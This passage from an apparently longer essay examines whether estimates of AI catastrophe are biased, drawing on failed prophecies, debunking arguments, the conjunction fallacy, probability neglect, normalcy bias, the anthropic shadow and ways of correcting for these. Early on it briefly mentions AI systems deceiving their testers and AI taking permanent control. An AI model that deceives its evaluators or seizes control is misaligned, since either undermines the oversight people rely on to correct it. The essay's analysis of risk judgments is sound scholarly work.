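One view is that our survival makes it very unlikely that the forecasts were that good. The philosopher John Leslie compared a similar case to a prisoner who faces fifty expert marksmen, all of whom miss. He could not wonder about it if they had hit him, but he still has reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. The opposing view is that survivors always have a record of survival, however dangerous the past was, so the record cannot help them estimate the danger. The two views disagree about whether our being here to ask the question is evidence or something the question already assumes.

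This difficulty doesn't apply to most of the forecasts on the list. Christ's return in 1844 would have left plenty of witnesses, and so would Martin's flood, which was supposed to devastate North America, but neither happened. Many AI catastrophes would also leave witnesses. If AI killed three billion people or took permanent control, the survivors could record that the warnings had been right. The missing-witness argument therefore defends only forecasts of total extinction against the charge of repeated failure.

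A better reason to set most of the list aside is that those forecasts rested on scripture, numerology or messages from aliens. Their failure is good evidence against those methods. It is little evidence against a forecast from engineers who have watched AI systems deceive their testers, just as the failure of astrology is little evidence against weather forecasting.

Secular warnings make a closer comparison, and their record is mixed. Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and nothing on that scale happened. In 1976 American health officials feared a repeat of the 1918 influenza after an outbreak killed a soldier in New Jersey. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people, but no pandemic followed. In September 2019 an international panel warned of a fast-moving respiratory disease that could kill 50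 to 80 million people. COVID-19 appeared within months, and the World Health Organization estimates that it directly or indirectly caused about 15 million deaths in its first two years.

Nuclear war is perhaps the most instructive case. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has kept a "Doomsday Clock" close to midnight since 1947, and no nuclear war has come. Historians know of several close calls, including the Soviet false alarm of 1983, and few people conclude that the danger was imaginary, though the warnings would look like a long failed prophecy if judged only by outcomes. People may also act on such warnings and so prevent the outcome that would have proved them right.

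AI catastrophe differs from pandemics and nuclear war. Pandemics have happened many times, so specialists can estimate how often they recur, and the power of nuclear weapons was clear from 1945. AI has never caused a catastrophe, and the systems that people fear most may not exist yet. AI researchers also have a poor record of forecasting their own field. Herbert Simon, one of its founders, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. More recently, forecasters have underestimated progress, for example by giving AI only a small chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. That record justifies wide uncertainty about AI, and discounting all predictions of catastrophe by the same amount would not express it.

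In *Dreaming of the End of the World*, the philosopher Neil Levy takes the taste for apocalypse seriously but proposes looking at how particular believers behave. A 2012 Ipsos poll found that one person in seven around the world thought the end was near, yet few of them seem to have taken out large loans they expected never to repay. Levy suspects that many people enjoy such predictions much as they enjoy a zombie film. Climate scientists are different, because they face hostile scrutiny of their evidence and make sacrifices that match their forecasts, such as not having children. Levy also notes that few experts endorsed Ehrlich's predictions and that the supposed scientific consensus in the 1970s that an ice age was coming is a myth. A count of papers from 1965 to 1979 found 7 that predicted cooling and 44 that predicted warming.

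By this test, much of the public's fear of AI looks shallow. In The Argument's poll, expecting extinction from AI hardly affected whether voters ranked AI among their top issues. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic over his fears, looks like a true believer. Levy thinks it is too soon to judge whether experts who give high estimates of catastrophe are responding to good evidence. Their sincerity would not show that they are, since some Millerites were sincere enough to give up their businesses.

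### When does a belief's origin count against it?

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a claim because of where it came from, without looking at the reasons for it. In 1932 the physicist Leo Szilard read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, which describes cities destroyed by atomic bombs. The next year he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, and he later said that reading Wells had helped him see what it could mean. Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, had just dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". A critic who dismissed Szilard's fear in 1933 because it came partly from a novel would have been wrong about the danger.

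Two speakers in *Why They Disagree* attribute the public's fear of AI to fiction and culture. Another attributes talk of extinction to men's anxiety about losing status. Neither explanation, even if true, shows how dangerous AI is. A fourth speaker compares talk of doom to a new religion, saying that its proponents make something up when asked how AI would kill everyone. Unlike the others, this objection concerns the quality of the reasons, so a critic can test it by comparing the proposed mechanisms with what AI systems do.

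The origin of a belief can still be a good reason to doubt it. The philosopher Richard Joyce imagines a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo. If you learned that your belief came only from this pill, you should stop trusting it until you had checked a history book. Guy Kahane, another philosopher, gives the general form of such debunking arguments. If a process explains why a person holds a belief, and would have produced that belief whether or not it was true, then the belief is unjustified unless the person has other grounds for it.

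The first premise is hard to establish for AI. Even if people in general are drawn to stories about the end, that attraction may not explain a particular researcher's 20% estimate. The closest evidence, the 15% from Billet and colleagues, is correlational and concerns the public. The second premise is more plausible for some people's views than for others'. One young person interviewed about the mental health app based part of their view of AI on a *Mission: Impossible* film. The film's writers would have invented a villainous AI whether or not real systems were dangerous, so a debunking argument works well against that part of the view.

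Even a successful debunking argument only removes a reason to believe. A thermometer that is stuck at 39°C gives no evidence of fever, but it gives no evidence of good health either. Take Ruth again, who starts at 5%, and suppose that she hears a warning from a friend. If he judges such things on the evidence, he would give the warning 80% of the time when the danger was real and 20% of the time when it was not. The warning would then count four to one in favour of danger and raise her estimate to about 17%. But suppose there is an even chance that he loves stories about the end and would have warned her whatever the facts. The ratio falls to

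(0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 1.5

and her estimate rises only to about 7%. If she became certain that he would have warned her regardless, she would go back to 5%. Nothing about his love of apocalypse gives her a reason to go lower.

The third step of the religious argument is therefore reasonable only if it means giving some people's testimony less weight the more a taste for apocalypse explains what they say. The promise that AI will soon abolish disease and death should be discounted in the same way. Geraci originally drew the comparison with people who made that promise, so it counts against them more directly than against people who fear a catastrophe.

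## Which biases push the estimates up, which push them down, and can they be corrected?

A taste for stories about the end of the world is one of several things that can distort estimates of AI catastrophe, and some of the others push estimates down. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) is an early list of biases drawn from laboratory psychology. Eliezer Yudkowsky is not a neutral guide, since he later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, but his chapter includes reasons to distrust people who agree with him. He also uses his own forecast as an example. He once put a 90% chance on somebody developing AI between 2005 and 2025, and by 2008 he thought the figure was "complete gibberish".

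Yudkowsky complained that nobody had yet run experiments on how people think about extinction. A few experiments now deal with AI, but most of the evidence still comes from research on other risks, such as floods and cancer.

### Detailed stories

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman surveyed 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that both this and a Soviet invasion of Poland would happen that year. The second outcome cannot be more likely than the first, because it includes the first. Yet the average estimate was 0.14% for the first and 0.47% for the second.

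This is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a combination of events to be more likely than one of them alone. An invasion gives the superpowers a reason to fall out, so the longer story is easier to believe. A month-by-month account of how AI could take over, such as the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, might have the same effect. Every added detail makes that exact story less likely, even if it makes the story feel more real.

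Adding detail to a story does not always raise estimates. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated a classic test of this effect with 1,032 people. Participants read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice. One group estimated that, on average, 9.9 of 100 people like her were bank tellers, while another estimated that 18.8 were bank tellers and feminists. But when participants read about James, a rebellious dropout from a bohemian family, the average estimates were 18.4 for "Republicans" and 15.2 for "Republicans and artists".

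Even a clear conjunction error does not show which estimate is wrong. A comment on the LessWrong post *Conjunction Fallacy* makes this point about the Istanbul forecasters. Those asked only about diplomatic relations may have estimated too low because they had not thought of Poland. Someone who raises her estimate after reading an AI scenario may likewise have learned of a danger she had overlooked. She would be mistaken, though, to rate that scenario as more likely than AI catastrophe by any route.

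People tend to overestimate the chance that several events will all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one of them will. If seven independent events each have a 90% chance, the chance that all of them happen is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. If each has a 10% chance, the chance that at least one happens is about 52%. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe requires seven things to go wrong in turn should therefore suspect that she is overestimating the risk, while someone who thinks any one of seven failures would be enough should suspect that she is underestimating it.

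Yudkowsky treats extinction from any cause as an outcome that many different dangers could bring about. The forecaster Nuño Sempere takes AI catastrophe to be closer to an outcome that requires several steps to all happen. For example, Sempere (2023) argues in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* that causing a great disaster and then killing everyone are separate steps.

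### Ignoring the probability

Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, argues that when people feel strongly about an outcome, they focus on how bad it is and largely ignore how likely it is. His main evidence comes from Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. Participants imagined an experiment that carried some chance of a bad outcome and said how much they would pay to avoid taking part. When the outcome was losing $20, the median payment was $1 to avoid a 1% chance and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. When it was a painful but harmless electric shock, the medians were $7 and $10 for the same chances.

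Sunstein then asked 83 law students in Chicago how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some read only that the risk was of cancer, and others read a gruesome description of the disease. These were the average payments:

| Risk of cancer | Plain description | Gruesome description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $71 | $133 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $194 | $241 |

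Removing a risk ten times as large should be worth roughly ten times as much. Payments rose by 173% with the plain description and by 81% with the gruesome one. Sunstein expected this pattern, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant in so small a group.

Later evidence is mixed. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat part of Rottenstreich and Hsee's work, a 2018 study that tested attractive outcomes instead of shocks and found a small effect in the opposite direction to the original. But in the experiment in *Money does not stink*, people were less sensitive to probability when they gambled with real bad smells than with real money.

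Neglecting probability can also make people ignore a risk entirely. Sunstein cites a study in which 90% of people said they would not wear a seat belt after learning that their chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip. Over 40,000 trips, that risk adds up to about 1 in 100.

All these experiments gave people a probability and measured how they responded to it, whereas people estimating the risk of AI catastrophe have to supply the probability themselves. Probability neglect might therefore raise their concern and support for strict laws without changing the number they give, unless they choose a number to express how alarmed they feel. Sunstein adds that people may be right to focus on the worst case when nobody can assign a probability, and some people would say nobody can for AI catastrophe.

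### Looking harder for one side's arguments

Sempere's main criticism is that a small, clever community has spent years looking for arguments that AI is dangerous, while no comparable group has looked for arguments that it is not. People who find the danger implausible when they first hear of it usually work on something else.

Suppose each side has ten good arguments. The worried community has found eight of its ten, and the few people searching on the other side have found two. A newcomer who reads everything and judges each argument fairly will be reasoning soundly from an unrepresentative sample, with eight arguments on one side and two on the other.

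Sempere relies on his own impressions rather than measurements, and he warns that he may be rationalising a feeling of unease. Even if one side has put in more effort, that does not show it is wrong. One of his fellow forecasters pointed out that defenders of evolution also built up a large stock of replies to creationists. AI companies employ thousands of capable people with a financial interest in finding reassuring arguments, so the search may have been less one-sided than it looks from inside the safety community.

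Sempere estimates the chance of catastrophe at about 10%. He objects to people who are nearly certain of it, such as someone he met at a social event who gave a 96% chance of doom by 2070 despite doing badly on a test of calibration (how well stated probabilities match how often things happen).

### Expecting things to go on as usual

Normalcy bias is the tendency to assume that the future will resemble the past, even when there are signs of danger. Yudkowsky cites research showing that people on flood plains treated the worst flood they remembered as the worst they needed to prepare for. Dams and levees stopped the frequent small floods, so people took fewer precautions, and the rare large floods then did so much damage that the average yearly cost went up. AI has so far caused nothing like a global catastrophe, so people may similarly treat the harms they have seen, such as fraud and lost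 jobs, as the limit of what it can do.

Optimism bias is the tendency to expect things to turn out better than they do. In one study, psychology students predicted when they would finish their theses, both realistically and if everything went as badly as it could. On average they took 55 days, 22 more than their realistic prediction and 7 more than their worst case. A company that expects to solve its safety problems before it releases a powerful system may be making the same mistake. But the same optimism can make engineers underestimate how long the system will take to build, and so expect the danger too early.

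People also underestimate exponential growth, in which a quantity keeps multiplying by the same factor. If something doubles every year and has grown from 1 to 16 in four years, it will reach 16,384 after another ten. Someone who keeps adding the latest yearly increase of 8 will predict 96. In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to extend series like this by intuition, and in some versions about two-thirds gave answers below a tenth of the correct value. Trippenbach and colleagues think this bias leads the public to dismiss warnings about AI, and they cite later work in which even highly educated people who knew about the bias showed it.

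Forecasters underestimated recent AI progress, which is consistent with a tendency to underestimate exponential growth, but nobody has shown that this bias was the cause. A forecaster may also have good reasons to doubt that an exponential trend will last, since many such trends slow down.

### Large numbers, death and embarrassment

In a study of oil ponds that kill migrating birds, three groups of people said how much extra tax they would pay for nets to save the birds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. People do much the same with human lives. In another study, the stated risk from drinking water rose 600-fold, but the amount people would pay to remove it only quadrupled, from $3.78 to $15.23.

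People's concern does not grow in proportion to the number of lives at stake, an effect psychologists call psychophysical numbing. It probably lowers the priority people give to extinction more than the probability they assign to it. Yudkowsky suspects that people also think differently about extinction. He offers the anecdotal observation that he has heard people who would never hurt a child say that perhaps humanity does not deserve to survive.

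Trippenbach and colleagues base their claim that people avoid reminders of death on terror management theory, which holds that such reminders make people defend the values and beliefs they already have. In the theory's best-known experiment, from 1989, judges in Arizona set bail for a woman accused of prostitution. Judges who had first answered questions about their own death set an average of $455, compared with $50 for the others. The experiment found harsher punishment, which doesn't show that reminders of death lower people's estimates of danger. A large replication of another of the theory's experiments later found no effect. Fear of death is also only one possible reason why extinction did badly in Trippenbach and colleagues' message test.

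People can also dismiss a danger because it sounds absurd. When Leo Szilard suggested in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium might make a bomb possible, the physicist Enrico Fermi replied "Nuts!" According to Szilard's later account, when a colleague asked what he meant, Fermi said there was only a remote possibility, perhaps ten percent. The colleague replied that ten percent is not remote if people may die of it. Fermi's estimate was not especially low, but he found the idea too absurd to act on.

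Other people's calm can make a danger seem less real too. Bibb Latané and John Darley had smoke seep into a room where students were waiting. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported it, compared with 10% of those sitting with two people who were secretly working for the experimenters and ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky thinks something similar happens with existential risks, because people look around to see whether anyone else is alarmed while trying to appear calm themselves. This may also be why some British respondents left AI off their lists of extinction risks.

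### The anthropic shadow

Nobody will ever find evidence of a past event that killed all life on Earth, because nobody would be left to find it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this makes people underestimate natural disasters when they count past ones. Suppose that a huge volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period and that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Among worlds where people are still alive at the end of the period, the share that had an eruption is

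(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 9%

Survivors who look for traces of an eruption will find them only 9% of the time, so they may think eruptions are 5.5 times rarer than they are.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that survival is itself evidence of safety. Suppose geologists are unsure whether the chance of an eruption was 10% or 50%, and they find no trace of one. If they take their own survival for granted, this finding barely favours the safer theory, because survivors would probably see no eruption under either:

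(0.9 ÷ 0.91) ÷ (0.5 ÷ 0.55) ≈ 1.09

But people were also more likely to survive if the safer theory is true, by a factor of 0.91 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 1.65. Multiplying the two factors gives 1.8, the same ratio the geologists would have got by dividing 90% by 50% and ignoring survival. Thomas thinks the two effects cancel, so the historical record is a reliable guide.

The dispute is about whether survivors may count their own survival as evidence. Philosophers disagree on the same question in John Leslie's thought experiment about fifty marksmen. The answer matters little for AI, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to correct. Ćirković and colleagues limit their argument to dangers whose frequency scientists estimate mainly from records on Earth, such as asteroid impacts.

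### All the biases together

The table covers the biases in this section and the influences discussed earlier. "Shown for AI" means researchers measured the effect in people's answers about AI.

| Influence | Direction | Who is affected | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in percentages instead of odds | Up for small risks | Mostly the public | Shown for AI, but not which format is more accurate |
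| Saying "fifty-fifty" to mean "don't know" | Usually up | Mostly the public | Argued |
| Being asked about a rare event at all | Up | Everyone | Shown for other events |
| Anchors | Towards the number seen | Everyone | Shown for other questions |
| Liking or disliking AI | Down or up | The public more than experts | Shown for other technologies; only correlations for AI |
| Passing cheerfulness or sadness | Down or up | Everyone | Shown for other risks, with mixed later results |
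| Fear and anger | Fear up, anger down | Everyone | Shown for terrorism, with mixed later results |
| Headlines and warnings | Up | Newcomers most | Shown for fear of AI, but some of the change may be learning |
| Counting repeated claims as independent | Usually up | Everyone | Argued |
| Having the other party in power | Up | Supporters of the party out of power | Some AI polls fit, but other causes could explain them |
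| Values and general gloom | Either | The public | Small correlations for AI |
| Expecting the world to end soon | Up | About a third of Americans | Correlation with other global risks |
| Choosing to work on AI safety | Up | Safety researchers | Argued |
| Colleagues, salary and reputation | Either | Experts | Shown for toxicologists; no gap between industry and universities for AI |
| Expecting little change | Down | Superforecasters | Shown for AI progress; argued for catastrophe |
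| Detailed scenarios | Up | Everyone | Shown for other forecasts, but only with some stories |
| Probability neglect | Concern up, or down to nothing | Everyone | Shown for other risks, with mixed later results |
| A one-sided search for arguments | Up | People who follow the debate | Argued |
| Normalcy and optimism | Mostly down | Everyone | Shown for other risks |
| Underestimating exponential growth | Down | Everyone, including the well educated | Shown for series of numbers |
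| Numbness to large numbers | Concern down | Everyone | Shown for other risks |
| Avoiding thoughts of death | Down | The public | Argued |
| Dismissing what sounds absurd, or what others ignore | Down | Everyone | Shown for other dangers; a hint in AI polls |
| Anthropic shadow | Down, if it exists | People who estimate from past disasters | Argued and disputed |

Counting the biases in the table would not show whether estimates are too high or too low overall, because one strong bias can outweigh ten weak ones and the count depends on how finely psychologists have divided the subject. The evidence on AI estimates is also thin. Switching from percentages to odds is the only change in the table that clearly moved people's stated probabilities of AI catastrophe without giving them any evidence about AI.

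### What an unknown bias does to an estimate

Ruth, the hypothetical respondent from earlier, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. Suppose four influences may each have multiplied her odds by an unknown amount within a range. The numbers are invented.

| Influence on Ruth | Lowest multiplier | Highest multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Answering in percentages | 1 | 2 |
| Hearing mostly one side's arguments | 1 | 2 |
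| Expecting things to go on as usual | 2/3 | 1 |
| Dismissing what sounds absurd | 1/2 | 1 |
| All four together | 1/3 | 4 |

We divide her stated odds by the combined multiplier to find the odds her evidence supports. If the biases quadrupled her odds, her evidence supports odds of 1 to 76, or about 1.3%. If they cut her odds to a third, it supports 3 to 19, or about 13.6%. Her 5% estimate could be nearly four times too high or nearly three times too low.

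Ruth should widen her range when she learns that people exaggerate frightening risks and ignore unfamiliar ones. But she has no reason to raise or lower her estimate until she knows how large each effect is.

Measuring even one bias would help. If an experiment showed that the percentage format had doubled her odds, the combined multiplier would lie between 2/3 and 4. Her evidence would then support an estimate between 1.3% and 7.3%, which would give her a reason to lower her own.

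The calculation assumes that the four influences are separate. If two of them were the same feeling, multiplying them would count it twice. The invented multipliers are also too small to explain some real disagreements. In the Forecasting Research Institute's exercise between opponents, the sceptics finished at 0.12% and the concerned group at 20%, a difference in odds of a factor of about 200. If one group's biases had quadrupled its odds and the other's had cut its odds to a third, they would explain only a factor of 12. But the real effects may be much larger than the invented multipliers, since changing the answer format moved the public's median by a factor of 600,000.

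### Asking in several ways

Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second group is part of the first, so it can't be larger, but 65% of the students gave it a higher figure. Only 25% made this error when asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, and 11% did when they also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55. Chandrashekar and colleagues also asked for counts out of 100, but people still made the same error in the Linda problem, so the format does not remove it everywhere.

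Sunstein reports that visual aids and comparisons with familiar risks can help people respond sensibly to small probabilities. For AI catastrophe, asking in several formats would show how firmly people hold their estimates, but not which estimate to use. Averaging doesn't solve this, because the result depends on which average is used. The ordinary average of the public's two medians, 2% and 1 in 30 million, is about 1 in 100, while the geometric mean, which suits numbers of very different sizes, is about 1 in 39,000.

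### Breaking the question into steps

Splitting a scenario into steps makes people consider everything that has to happen, which counteracts the appeal of a good story. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* does this with six premises about AI by 2070. Its original probabilities were 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, each assuming that the earlier premises held:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

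If every premise were ten percentage points less likely, the result would be about 1.6%, and if every premise were ten points more likely, with the last one capped at 100%, it would be about 12.7%. Someone who sets the probability of each step slightly too low can therefore end up with a final estimate that is much too low without making any obvious mistake. A list of steps also leaves out catastrophes that happen in some other way.

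Nate Soares has argued that breaking the question into steps biases estimates of AI catastrophe downward. Sempere thinks the answers may instead be low because a catastrophe really does require several things to happen, and he would give some weight to each explanation. Forecasters could test the method on questions that will resolve within a year or two. Half would break each question into steps, half would give a single number, and they could then compare the two groups' accuracy.

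### Training and scoring

Yudkowsky describes experiments in which people gave a low and a high guess for some quantity, such as total American egg production, and were supposed to be 98% sure that the true value lay between them. The true value should have fallen outside the range 2% of the time, but in one group it did so 34% of the time. After experimenters showed people their results and explained calibration at length, the figure fell to 19% on new questions, which means the ranges were still far too narrow. Ruth's range of multipliers is probably too narrow as well if she had to guess it.

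Just telling people about a bias may do nothing to correct it. In an experiment based on a real lawsuit, people judged whether a city had been negligent in failing to guard against a flood. Only about a quarter of those who didn't know about the flood thought the city should have taken precautions. Of those who knew the flood had happened, 57% called the city negligent, as did 56% of those who knew but were also told not to let hindsight influence them.

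Knowing about biases can make people worse at reasoning if they look for biases only in their opponents. Yudkowsky advises critics to find the factual errors in an argument first, and asks why the arguer's psychology would matter if there are no errors.

Scoring gives people the feedback that training depends on. Someone can learn from her scores that she is overconfident about AI progress, but the results of the 2022 tournament suggest that she would learn little from this about the chance of extinction.

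### Arguing with opponents

*On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* reports that far fewer people made the conjunction error in the Linda problem when they could discuss it with others, especially in groups of three rather than two. Small payments for correct answers also helped, although Yudkowsky reads the wider research as showing that incentives usually do not remove biases.

Discussion probably works well on this problem because one member of the group can explain the correct answer to the rest. Nobody can do that for the risk of AI catastrophe, which may be one reason eight weeks of argument between sceptics and concerned specialists changed so little.

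Opponents can agree on how to test their disagreement. Kahneman and the psychologist Ralph Hertwig disagreed about whether people make conjunction errors only because they misread the word "and". In 2001 they ran experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and the results were mixed. Twenty years later, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated this design in a larger study, and rewording "and" made no difference to the results for either the Linda or the James problem. This made the question much narrower, though it did not prove either man completely right.

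### Recording a mood and asking again

In 1983 Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore reported that people called on rainy days said they were less satisfied with their lives than people called on sunny days. The difference disappeared when the interviewer first asked about the weather, apparently because people then realised where their gloom came from. This suggests that Ruth could protect her estimate by noting her mood before she gives it. But a 2013 study of about a million Americans found hardly any link between weather and life satisfaction, so the original effect may have been a fluke. People are also poor judges of what influences them. In anchoring experiments, participants often deny that an irrelevant number affected their answer when the results show that it did.

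Asking people for the same estimate several times can reduce the effect of passing influences such as mood, even if they don't know how those influences affect them. Suppose Ruth puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 4%, 12% and 6% when asked at one-month intervals, having forgotten her earlier answers and learned nothing new about AI. Her evidence hasn't changed, so the spread roughly measures how much passing influences affect her. Averaging the three answers would cancel some of that effect, but it wouldn't correct for a gloom she has felt for ten years, because that would have influenced all three answers in the same way.
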